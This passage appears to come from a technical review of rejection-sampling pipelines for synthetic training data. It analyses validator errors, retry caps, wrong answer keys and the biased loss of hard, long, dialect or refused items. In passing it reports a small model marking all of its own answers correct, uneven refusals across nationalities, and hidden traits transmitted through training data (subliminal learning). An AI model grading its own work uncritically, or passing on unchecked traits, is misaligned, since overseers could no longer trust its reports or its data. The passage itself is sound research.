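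On the JSON and pattern-matching tasks, an output counts as correct if it is valid, so the accuracy of the generate-and-discard baseline is the share of tasks with at least one valid output in ten, which is acceptance within a cap of K = 10. Of the JSON tasks, 15.5% failed all ten attempts, roughly half the share that fail on a single attempt. If every task had the average pass probability of 0.683, only about one in 100,000 would have failed all ten. A loop with ten independent retries would have discarded the 15.5%, but constraints with correction recovered more than a third of them. In pattern matching, the loop would have discarded 22% of tasks, and constraints recovered nearly all of them.

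## What happens when the validator makes mistakes

The previous sections counted every pass as a success, but a validator can pass a bad candidate (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). One task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also cuts off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contain only whole numbers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, caught the error with a longer set of tests.

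### How many accepted examples are good

Let r be the chance that a candidate is good, s the chance that a good candidate passes, and f the chance that a bad one passes. An attempt then gives a good pass with probability rs and a bad pass with probability (1 − r)f, so the share of accepted examples that are good is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

For a single item, the share of accepted candidates that are good does not depend on the retry cap K, because independent retries preserve the relative odds of the candidates that pass. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves that an item's chance of ending with a good example is this share multiplied by φ_K, the chance of acceptance within the cap. Raising K brings that chance closer to the share but never above it.

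The running example has so far assumed a perfect validator. Suppose instead that the validator still passes every good candidate (s = 1) but also passes 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05), while r stays at 0.8 for easy examples, 0.3 for medium ones and 0.02 for hard ones. The pass probabilities rise to 0.81, 0.335 and 0.069. About 1% of accepted easy examples are bad, compared with 10% of medium ones and 71% of hard ones.

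| Cap K | Yield | Hard share of accepted | Good share of accepted | Both hard and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1.2% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 3.4% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 7.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 10.0% | 89.0% | 2.9% |

Raising the cap on attempts therefore covers more items but lets in more bad examples. Going from 5 attempts to 20 adds 8.5 accepted examples per 100 items, of which 3.7 are bad. Going from 20 to 100 adds another 2.4, of which 1.7 are bad. The attempt number is a rough guide to quality, since 96% of the examples accepted on the first attempt are good, but only 77% of those accepted on the fifth, 54% on the tenth and 30% on the twentieth.

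A false acceptance also stops the retries before the item gets a good example. With a perfect validator, a hard item has a 33% chance of getting a good example within 20 attempts, and would eventually get one if retries were unlimited. With this validator, the chance within 20 attempts is 22%, and raising the cap can't increase it beyond 29%.

This does not show up in the measures from earlier sections, some of which even improve. At K = 20, the faulty validator raises the yield from 93.3% to 97.6% and reduces the total variation distance from the intended mix from 0.064 to 0.022, because bad examples take the place of the missing hard ones. But only 2.3% of the accepted examples are both hard and good, compared with 3.6% under the perfect validator.

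A more detailed log would not help either. A pass rate of 6.9% on hard items could come from a perfect validator and a generator that succeeds 6.9% of the time, or equally from a generator that never succeeds and a validator that passes 6.9% of its failures. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning against an automatic check. If the training record contains no information about correctness beyond the check's verdicts, no method can tell from it whether any accepted response is wrong. To find out, someone has to label some of the accepted responses by other means.

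### Items with no good answer, or the wrong one in the key

With a perfect validator, an item that the generator cannot solve never enters the dataset. If the validator accepts 5% of bad outputs (f = 0.05), such an item has a 23% chance of entering within five attempts and a 64% chance within 20, and the accepted example is always bad.

An item with a wrong answer key is even worse, because the validator rejects correct solutions and accepts only those that match the wrong answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the answer with 0 for 20% of its mathematics questions. Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution ending in 0 for 4.3% of the corrupted questions with two attempts per question, and for 28.1% with 16. The paper's counts imply that about 9% of the resulting training pairs rewarded a wrong answer with two attempts, and about 15% with 16. In the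 16-attempt run, the corruption reduced the number of usable pairs by only 5.7%, so a team monitoring the yield would hardly have noticed that a fifth of the keys were wrong.

Datasets that people have prepared carefully also contain wrong reference answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or unphysical.

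### Evidence on repeated sampling with imperfect checks

Stroebl and colleagues studied the same loop when it is used to answer questions rather than to produce synthetic data, with a model resampled until an answer passes. Their validator was the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of Python problems. They then used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests, to check whether the passing programs were really correct.

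Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Many of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because the share of their passing programs that were correct was lower than that accuracy. A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

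The share of wrong programs among the passes also rose with the number of attempts because, as in the running example, the problems were mostly either easy or hard, and the easy ones dropped out early. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a model with two kinds of problem to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, with 58% easy problems (r = 0.87), 42% hard ones (r = 0.13), s = 1 and f = 0.25. Under the formula above, 83.5% of the accepted programs would be correct at K = 1 and 71.6% with no cap. A single attempt at a hard problem has a 13% chance of producing a correct pass and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one.

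A cap can therefore be too high even if attempts are free. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, then looked for the cap with the highest total. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best cap was five or fewer for all four models they examined. By the same calculation, the best cap for the running example is 10 if a bad example does as much harm as a good one does good, and 4 if it does four times as much harm. For some of the models, including the Code Llama family, errors rose much more slowly with the number of attempts and the best cap was higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this.

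These models are now old, and the paper only hypothesised that the same limit would apply to training data. Rao and colleagues later tested this on training data. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a solution passed if its answer matched the reference answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a passing solution, then drew 100 passing solutions from each group. Mathematicians with PhDs checked these solutions without knowing which group each came from.

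| When the first pass came | Bad, according to mathematicians | Bad, according to a 32B reasoning model | Bad, according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| On attempts 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| On attempts 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The error rate rises in all three sets of judgements, as the formula predicts. The first group contains only problems with one pass and one failure in the first two attempts. This leaves out the easiest problems, so 28% overstates the error rate for early passes in general. Every one of these solutions matched the answer key, so the errors must be mostly in the reasoning. The harm to training is less clear. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,000 pairs of passing and failing solutions, its accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% whether the pairs came from 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem, although the study's text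 describes a decline at 16.

### The false acceptance rate is not a constant

The running example uses the same f for every item and generator, which simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic. Iyengar measured f for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rises steeply with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's failures tend to be nearly right, so a short set of tests misses more of them.

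Iyengar calls this a replication of the 2024 result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of passes that are wrong, which falls as models improve. That share can fall even while the share of failures that pass rises. If a strong model succeeds 90% of the time and 31% of its failures pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model succeeds 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its failures pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

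A pipeline that switches to a better generator therefore can't reuse its old estimate of f. For validators that return a score, resetting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 8B under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar instead set the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9.

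f can also vary with difficulty. A model that judged proposed fixes for a set of real GitHub issues was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. If the validator in the running example passed only 1% of bad candidates for hard items, 33% of the accepted hard examples would be bad instead of 71%. A team has to measure whether its own validator is more lenient on easy or hard items.

### Adding more judges

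In theory, adding a second validator whose errors are independent of the first's is very effective. If each validator passes all good candidates and 5% of bad ones, requiring candidates to pass both raises the share of accepted hard examples that are good from 29% to 89%.

Language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar used released verdicts from eight judge models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote reinforces the verdicts most judges share, so it can make the accepted set less accurate. This happens when voting multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

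| Test set | Acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls relative to one | Acceptance of right answers, nine calls relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.05 | × 1.03 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | × 0.75 | × 1.07 |

With nine judge calls per candidate, the highest achievable share of correct answers among those accepted, averaged over problems, stayed at 72% on MATH-500 but rose from 57% to 64% on GPQA. The additional calls would therefore have been worthwhile only on GPQA.

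At the other extreme, a validator that passes everything has s = f = 1, and the formula reduces to r. The small model in Mirzaei's study did this when it marked all of its own answers correct. Asking a model to choose the best of its own eight samples was not much better. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking the most common answer among the same eight samples was more accurate than the model's own choice by 8.0 percentage points on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. At 7 billion parameters, the gap was 2 points or less.

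### Good candidates that fail

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem, because the loop can keep sampling until a good candidate passes. They are right if the validator rejects good candidates at random. If s drops from 1 to 0.8 in the running example, the loop needs more attempts, and the share of accepted hard examples that are bad rises only from 71% to 75%.

However, strict validators usually reject particular kinds of good output, and retries can't make up for that. In the earlier example, two thirds of an item's accepted solutions use algebra and the rest use trial and error. If the validator passes every algebra solution but only half of the correct trial-and-error ones, the algebra share rises to 80%, whatever the retry cap. The loop still samples exactly from a target distribution, but the validator's uneven rejections are now part of that distribution.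 The dataset can lose an unusual proof or an answer in different units this way while the item still counts as a success.

In the worst case, a validator rejects every good candidate for an item. Stroebl and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It happened in *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, with a separate program for each task. Some programs rejected everything, and these caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a further batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs in each condition rejected everything. A pipeline that relied on such programs would discard about a third of its items however many attempts it allowed, and those items would look impossibly hard in the log.

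### Setting the threshold

With most validators that return a score, raising the score needed to pass lets through fewer bad samples but rejects more good ones. Cheng and colleagues measured this trade-off on the free-text parts of their patient records. They generated notes with Llama-3.1-70B, with a cap of ten attempts, and checked whether each note conveyed the required facts using a language-inference model, which scores how strongly a text implies a statement. They varied the passing score and compared the validator's verdicts with 500 samples checked by hand. Precision is the share of passing notes that are good, and recall is the share of good notes that pass (s).

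| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of the accepted data | Accepted notes with an error the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.871 | 0.992 | 0.913 | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.926 | 0.978 | 0.954 | 4.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.901 | 0.984 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.782 | 0.943 | 0.8% |

The accepted data was most accurate at the middle threshold, 0.85. Accuracy was lower at 0.70 because more bad notes passed. It also fell at 0.95, even though almost every pass was correct. Cheng and colleagues attribute this fall to their feedback retries. When the check wrongly rejects a good note, the generator receives feedback about a fault that isn't there and introduces real errors when it rewrites the note. Accuracy here is the share of matching fields, so it probably includes damage to fields that the language-inference check does not cover. That would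 explain why accuracy is 94.3% when precision is 99.8%.

With independent retries, a false rejection can't affect the next candidate, so a stricter threshold would require more attempts and reduce variety, but it wouldn't reduce accuracy. The figures at the strict end are also uncertain, because with 500 samples, a precision of 0.998 means that roughly one bad sample passed.

The best threshold also depends on the cap. In Iyengar's data on GitHub issues, an agent's first attempt fixed 32.5% of issues. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 from the judging model lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's proposed method for choosing settings used no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one from four attempts on. A missing training example usually does less harm than a wrong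 answer does to a user, so a filter can be worthwhile for training data even at K = 1.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Even an answer match that works perfectly can accept a bad example if the dataset is also meant to teach reasoning. The same formula applies, with r as the chance that a solution is sound and f as the chance that an unsound one reaches the right answer. If unsound solutions amount to guessing, f is about 0.25 for a question with four options and 0.5 for a yes/no question. For a hard item with r = 0.02, only 7.5% of accepted solutions to the four-option question would be sound, and 3.9% of those to the yes/no question.

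*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had people check solutions from Llama and Qwen models step by step. A solution with the right answer counted as flawed if it skipped an essential step, misapplied a theorem, misread the problem, or contained calculation errors that cancelled out. Minor slips did not count. Flawed solutions appeared for every model and benchmark, and sampling more solutions and choosing among them did not reduce their share. When tested as an automatic detector, GPT-4o was poor at finding them.

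Newer models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions on which a baseline model had reached the right answer only this way. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so typical rates should be lower. Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to a less selective set of hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. They counted any false claim, even one that did not affect the result, so the share of seriously flawed solutions is smaller.

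### Traits the validator does not check

A validator filters out only traits that affect whether a candidate passes. If retries are independent and a tenth of the candidates that would pass for an item share a stylistic habit or a slanted choice of examples, about a tenth of the accepted ones will too.

Outputs that the validator wrongly accepts can also differ from correct ones in traits it doesn't check. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules on naming, commenting and line length when writing code. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and every rule.

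Some traits may be impossible to find by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those sequences. The sequences never mentioned the trait, so a filter for mentions of cats would have rejected nothing, but the second model sometimes acquired the trait and named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so it may not occur with every training method.

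## Which items are discarded: hard, long and unusual ones

In the running example, hard items are the ones that run out of attempts. Measurements on real pipelines mostly show the same pattern, but pipelines also discard items because of their length or topic, even when the generator could have done the task.

### Hard mathematics questions

The best-documented case comes from mathematics. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) audited part of MetaMathQA, a leading synthetic dataset of the time. To build this part, the pipeline had GPT-3.5 answer the training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and kept the responses that matched the answer key. People had graded the questions from level 1 to level 5, the hardest. Level 5 had the most questions, but 51.1% of them had no accepted response in MetaMathQA, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the responses kept, the smallest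 share of any level.

When a pipeline draws the same number of responses for every question and keeps every correct one, the resulting dataset usually over-represents easy questions. Tong and colleagues note that this bias is weaker on GSM8K, where most questions are easy enough for the generator to solve.

Most of the hard questions were solvable. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open model, produced at least one correct response for 90% of a sample of MATH test questions with more than 100 draws per question, and for over 99% with enough draws.

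Tong and colleagues used this model to build two new datasets from the training questions of MATH and GSM8K. For one, they sampled each question until it had 40 correct responses. For the other, they set a target number of correct responses for each question in proportion to its difficulty, measured as the share of the model's responses that were wrong. The hardest questions had a target of 192, and every question had a target of at least one. They capped the draws per question in both datasets, and a question that reached the cap kept the correct responses it had.

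These rules take a lot of sampling. With a cap of 2,048 draws per question, over 90% of questions reached the target of 40 correct responses, which took about 5 million draws in total. The proportional rule needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws to get 90% of questions to their targets. For the hardest questions, both caps allow roughly 40 to 50 draws per correct response required, so about 90% of questions must have had a pass probability above roughly 0.02, which is the value for hard items in the running example.

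The actual run met the targets for over 95% of questions, using about 150 million draws and 160 GPU-days on A100 chips. Stopping at 90% for both datasets would have taken about 20 million draws, so most of the computation went to the last few percent of questions. Tong and colleagues suggest that a rate of 85% or 90% might have been enough.

They then trained several models on each dataset, and on a third dataset of about the same size (590,000 examples) made by the usual method with the same generator. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

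| Base model | Equal draws per question | Equal successes per question | Successes proportional to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The size and the generator were the same, so the gains must come from the mix of questions and responses. The middle column is the better test of the effect of the usual bias, because the proportional rule deliberately overrepresents hard questions. Equal successes account for most of the gain in every row. On GSM8K, where the questions are easier, all four models did slightly worse with the proportional rule than with equal draws.

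The two stronger base models gained only about one point. Tong and colleagues think these models had already learned during pretraining most of what they could learn from the questions, and would therefore gain more from new questions than from new responses to the old ones.

When Tong and colleagues made sure that every question in the equal-draws dataset had at least one response, accuracy on MATH barely changed. One response to a hard question is still outnumbered by dozens of responses to each easy one. Measuring coverage as the share of questions with at least one accepted example can therefore make a dataset look more balanced than it is. By contrast, small datasets built with the proportional rule can end up with no responses to easy questions, and adding one for each raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points.

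The validator here checked only final answers, so some of the hard examples that took the most sampling may teach bad reasoning. Judging by the accuracy figures, though, the hard examples seem to have helped overall.

### Whether an item is hard depends on how the generator samples

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found a similar spread on DeepMath, a newer and harder collection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%. Sampling every problem the same number of times would produce many near-duplicate solutions to the easy problems and hardly any correct solutions to the hard ones.

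On some problems with high failure rates, the model reached nearly the same wrong answer every time. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* attributes this to a systematic misunderstanding. If so, more draws from the same prompt will mostly repeat the error. The answer key could also be wrong, so these problems are worth checking by hand before running thousands of draws on them.

Other problems are discarded because the samples are too similar to each other. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tested the same Qwen model on 32,737 problems that it had solved at most once in four attempts. Ordinary sampling found a correct solution for 23.75% of them. Adding random embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent its input) to vary the model's reasoning raised this to 49.68% with the same number of draws. The difference is about 8,500 problems that the model could solve but a standard pipeline would have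 discarded.

Fine-tuning the model on the larger set of solutions gave an accuracy 1.66 points higher than fine-tuning on the smaller one. The larger set contained both more examples and more hard problems, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the change in mix. The gain is also modest given that coverage doubled, and is broadly in line with the small gains that Tong and colleagues found for models with extensive training in mathematics.

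A pipeline can also keep ordinary sampling but make more attempts at problems that remain unsolved. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, gives every problem 2 attempts, then gives 10 to those with no correct response and 100 to those that still have none.

### Leaving out unsolved items on purpose

Some teams discard unsolved items deliberately. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models to control physical agents, sorts its samples by how many of several attempts succeed. It keeps samples with mixed results and some that always succeed, but discards those that always fail, on the grounds that they are far beyond the model's current ability and could introduce faulty examples. *SlimSearcher* (2026) runs each web-research question four times and keeps only the questions with at least one success and one failure, to get ones that are "challenging yet solvable".

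Four attempts are too few to identify such questions. In the running example, this filter would keep 59% of easy items, 75% of medium ones and 8% of hard ones. The accepted questions would be 60% easy, 38% medium and 1.3% hard. Removing questions that pass every attempt cuts the number of easy items, but hard items are still nearly absent because all four attempts at them usually fail. A medium item, with a pass probability of 0.3, also has a 24% chance of failing all four attempts and being treated as impossible.

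Unsolved items can still be used elsewhere in a project. *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for the mathematics part of an Indian engineering entrance exam, sampled four responses per question during data collection. For 31,470 questions, none of the four was correct. The team left these questions out of the fine-tuning data but used them in a later reinforcement learning stage. The paper reports both this decision and the number of questions, so readers can tell what the fine-tuning data lacks.

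### Long items

Length limits also remove items, usually hard ones. This nearly distorted the published results of Mirzaei's comparison of self-criticism and fresh sampling. One method drew eight solutions to each question and put them all into a single prompt so that the model could choose the best. Solutions to competition problems are long, so the combined prompt often exceeded the server's limit of 4,096 tokens per request, and the server rejected 151 requests.

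For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, 78 of the 150 questions remained. With a single answer per question, the model scored 67.9% on those 78 and 47.3% on all 150. These figures imply that it solved only about 18 of the 72 discarded questions, or 25%. Harder questions tend to have longer solutions, so the limit filtered questions by difficulty, even though no question failed because its answers were wrong.

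The loss also changed the results for methods whose own requests had all succeeded. On the surviving questions, the version of Reflexion that always retries was 11.1 points worse than fresh samples, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Mirzaei then raised the limit to 16,384 tokens and reran the missing questions. On the full set, the gap shrank to 8.9 points but became significant (p = 0.043) because there was more data.

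Retrying these requests unchanged would not have helped. A synthetic data pipeline can fail in the same way when its judging model has to read a long candidate along with instructions and reference material. The log will then show a validation error even if the generator produced a good candidate.

The final results still had a second limit, a maximum of 1,024 tokens per response, which cut off some solutions to MATH-500 questions before the final answer. This made 16% of answers unreadable for the worst-affected method. Methods that draw several samples and vote lost well under 1% of their answers, because they need only a few finished samples.

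Comparing methods only on questions that all of them answered brings back the original problem, because those questions were shorter and easier. Only 84, 101 and 109 of the 150 questions qualified for the three model sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this restriction changed the result of having the model choose among its own eight samples from 2.4 points worse than fresh samples to 2.7 points better, and the second result was statistically significant. Mirzaei reports both analyses and treats any difference that appears in only one of them as suggestive.

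In a retry loop, an output limit also biases the dataset toward short solutions, and the yield doesn't show this. Suppose half the correct solutions to an item take 600 tokens and half take 1,400. With a limit of 1,024, the loop rejects every long solution and retries until it gets a short one. The item counts as a success, but the dataset contains only the shorter method. If the long solutions are longer because they include steps that check the work, the dataset will lack those steps.

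Some pipelines deliberately choose short examples. For each question, *SlimSearcher* trains on the correct record that scores best for using few tokens and tool calls. This makes sense if the goal is an efficient agent, but it adds a preference for short records to any loss the limits cause.

### Refusals by topic and by generator

Safety training makes generators refuse some requests, and the refusal rate can depend on who the request is about. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured this for tests of social bias, where refusals are often removed before scoring. They gave three small models prompts about American or North Korean people with mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and the other asked what to do in cases such as a request for housing assistance.

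Gemma 3 and Mistral refused nothing. Llama 3.1 (8B) refused often, and far more often when the person was North Korean.

| Prompts | Nationality | Llama refusals | Llama responses left | Responses left, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | American | 20 of 60 | 40 | 160 |
| How the model would feel | North Korean | 43 of 60 | 17 | 137 |
| What to do | American | 33 of 60 | 27 | 147 |
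| What to do | North Korean | 58 of 60 | 2 | 122 |

Responses about North Koreans still make up 45% or 46% of the remaining responses in each set, but nearly all of them come from the two models other than Llama. In the second set, Llama wrote 18% of the remaining responses about Americans and under 2% of those about North Koreans. A team that checked only the overall mix might miss this imbalance. If Llama has a recognisable style, a model trained on this data could learn to associate that style with Americans.

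The first set shows a sign of this. Among the remaining responses, 17.5% of those about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 5.8% of those about North Koreans. Llama wrote most of the disclaimers, and when it answered, it used them at similar rates for both nationalities. If it had answered every prompt and kept to those rates, the gap would have been about 6 points instead of 12, so the filter roughly doubled this difference in style.

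Retries would still leave many prompts unanswered. If every prompt in a group were equally likely to be refused, five independent attempts with Llama would get an answer to 95% of the second set's prompts about Americans, but to only 16% of those about North Koreans.

Refusals are also hard to detect reliably. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't". Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set used a curly apostrophe, and all 20 were about North Koreans. A search for the straight apostrophe alone would have found 38 refusals for North Koreans instead of 58, and the ratio between the groups would have dropped from 1.76 to 1.15. In a data pipeline, the 20 missed refusals would have entered the dataset as valid examples. The filter also removed valid responses, as four of the 67 it removed from the first set were not refusals.

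Refusal rates differ even more between generators. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 155,380 prompts to produce data for training hate speech detectors. The share of prompts that gave usable text ranged from 12.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 99.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each model received an eighth of all requests, but Llama wrote 19.5% of the usable text and Claude wrote 2.4%.

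This affected the content too. Six automatic judges labelled 18.7% of Llama's texts as hateful, compared with 4.3% of Claude's. Zhang and colleagues later balanced their training set across 34 identity groups and between hateful and harmless text, but they didn't balance the generators within each group. Most of the hateful text used to train a detector would therefore be in the style of the models that refuse least. Newer models will have different rates, so a pipeline with several generators needs to measure the rates for the models it uses.

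The opposite failure occurs when a pipeline is meant to collect refusals and the generator complies. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. They instructed the model to refuse harmful prompts and kept the responses that a separate safety model recognised as refusals. With one attempt per prompt, they lost 8,009 prompts (19.88%). The model had answered these prompts even when told to refuse, so they were probably among the ones where it most needed training. Up to four stages of retries, with stronger instructions in the later stages, reduced the loss to 79 prompts (0.20%).

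### When some methods lose more prompts than others

Capped retries are also common in evaluations, where losing items unevenly can distort a comparison between methods. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, studied how readily models side with users who ask for advice about personal conflicts. Before scoring a response, a judging model checked whether it engaged with the user's question. Some responses instead criticised the prompt's grammar or continued its text. If a response failed, the researchers drew another, and after five failures they dropped the prompt.

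Methods that relied on prompting failed this check more often than the paper's own training method. Judging from the width of the published confidence intervals, one method, which rewrites the user's message in the third person before answering, kept only about 700 of 1,000 prompts about harmful plans, presumably because the others failed the check five times. The trained method kept essentially all 1,000. By the bound in the section on the retry cap, the mix of prompts behind the third-person method's score could differ from the intended one by up to 30 percentage points.

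The scoring then excluded many more responses, because it counted only those that explicitly endorsed or criticised the user's action. The main measure is the share of these that endorsed it. On general advice questions, this was 82.6% for the untrained model and 48.9% for the trained one, but only 115 of 1,000 responses counted for the untrained model, compared with 282 for the trained one. The untrained model may take a clear position mainly when the user is plainly in the right. If so, some of the difference comes from which questions were counted.

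A pipeline can also lose every item. To make training data, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model play the people affected by a conflict and accept or veto each response, then trained it to prefer accepted responses to vetoed ones. The procedure worked with Qwen3-8B, but with Llama 3.1 8B and the same prompts, the simulated people vetoed every response, so there was nothing to train on. A complete failure like this is easy to notice, but if the vetoes had removed only 90% of the conflicts, the pipeline would have produced a smaller dataset and the problem might have gone unnoticed.

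### Dialects and rare combinations

A validator that scores standard language higher will reject more text in other varieties, even when the content is just as good. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared reward models' scores for the same material in mainstream English and in African American Language. In some cases, changing the dialect reversed which of two responses scored higher. The paper also found that text in African American Language is rare in the public datasets used to train such models, which is a likely reason for the bias.

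A small difference in average scores between two kinds of text causes more bias as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and text in a dialect scores 0.3 standard deviations lower on average than standard text. A threshold that passes half of the standard text passes 38% of the dialect text. A threshold that passes only the top 5% of standard text passes 2.6% of the dialect text, which is about half the rate.

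The same mechanism should apply to languages with little training data, where the generator writes less fluently and the judge is less reliable, but measurements of losses by language seem scarce. For rare combinations of attributes, the clearest evidence still comes from Cheng and colleagues' intensive-care records, where records of atypical patients passed much less often than those of typical ones.

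### How to detect a non-random loss

The most direct way to check which items are discarded is to calculate the failure rate for each kind of item. The categories have to come from the request, such as its topic, language, prompt length or specified attributes, because a discarded item has no accepted output to classify. Answer length, for example, is available only for items that passed, unless the pipeline also stores rejected candidates.

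López-Ávila and colleagues published a table of this kind for another part of their data, 12,175 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A safety model removed the prompts it classified as harmful, and a second check removed those that Qwen3-8B would not answer. These are some of the 18 types:

| Type of prompt | Generated | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a harmless second meaning | 3,345 | 1.3% |
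| Sensitive terms in professional contexts | 1,125 | 1.0% |
| Political metaphors | 1,080 | 3.7% |
| Satire and journalistic exaggeration | 95 | 6.3% |
| Demographic or policy statistics | 80 | 6.3% |
| All types | 12,175 | 1.8% |

A high discard rate in a small category can be weaker evidence than a lower rate in a larger one. The statistics category lost 5 of its 80 prompts, where the overall rate would predict between 1 and 2. Chance would produce a loss that large in about one category in 60, so it is not very surprising among 18 categories. The loss of 40 political metaphors, where the overall rate predicts about 20, is much harder to explain by chance. For a rare category, a team may have to generate extra items to measure the failure rate.

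Checking each response separately can't replace this comparison, because a single polite refusal doesn't show that another group is refused less often. Kashif and colleagues passed the refusals to seven bias detectors, including four judging models, and none identified the difference between nationalities. Most of the detectors that could tell responses apart rated refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the North Korean group look better treated. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group, with a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

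Even without categories, the number of attempts per item can show that items differ in how likely they are to pass. If retries were independent and every item had the same pass probability, the success rate would be the same in every round. In the running example, it falls from 57% in the first round to 38%, 24%, 18% and 15%. Items therefore differ in how likely they are to pass, and the discarded ones are not a random sample. This test doesn't work with feedback retries, because good feedback can raise the success rate in later rounds and hide the differences.

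Items that passed only on the last attempt indicate the direction of the bias but understate its size. In the running example, hard items make up 0.35% of examples accepted on the first attempt, 7.6% of those accepted on the fifth, and 64% of the items discarded after the fifth. Someone should therefore also read a sample of the discarded items.

Plotting the sizes of the surviving items can reveal losses caused by a limit. The longest surviving run in Mirzaei's data had generated 3,997 tokens, just under the limit of 4,096. Random server faults would have removed short and long runs alike and not left a maximum so close to the limit. After the rerun with more space, the longest run had 7,192 tokens. The same test works for prompt length, output length, execution time and number of steps. If the sizes stop abruptly near a limit, rerunning a small sample with a higher limit will show what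 was missing.

All these checks depend on records that pipelines often don't keep. López-Ávila and colleagues did not save the dropped prompts from their first build, so its loss rate is unknown. Their later logs also omit how many prompts each stage of retries recovered, so there is no way to tell whether a few more ordinary attempts would have worked as well as the stronger instructions.

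## What discarding failures does to the models trained on the data

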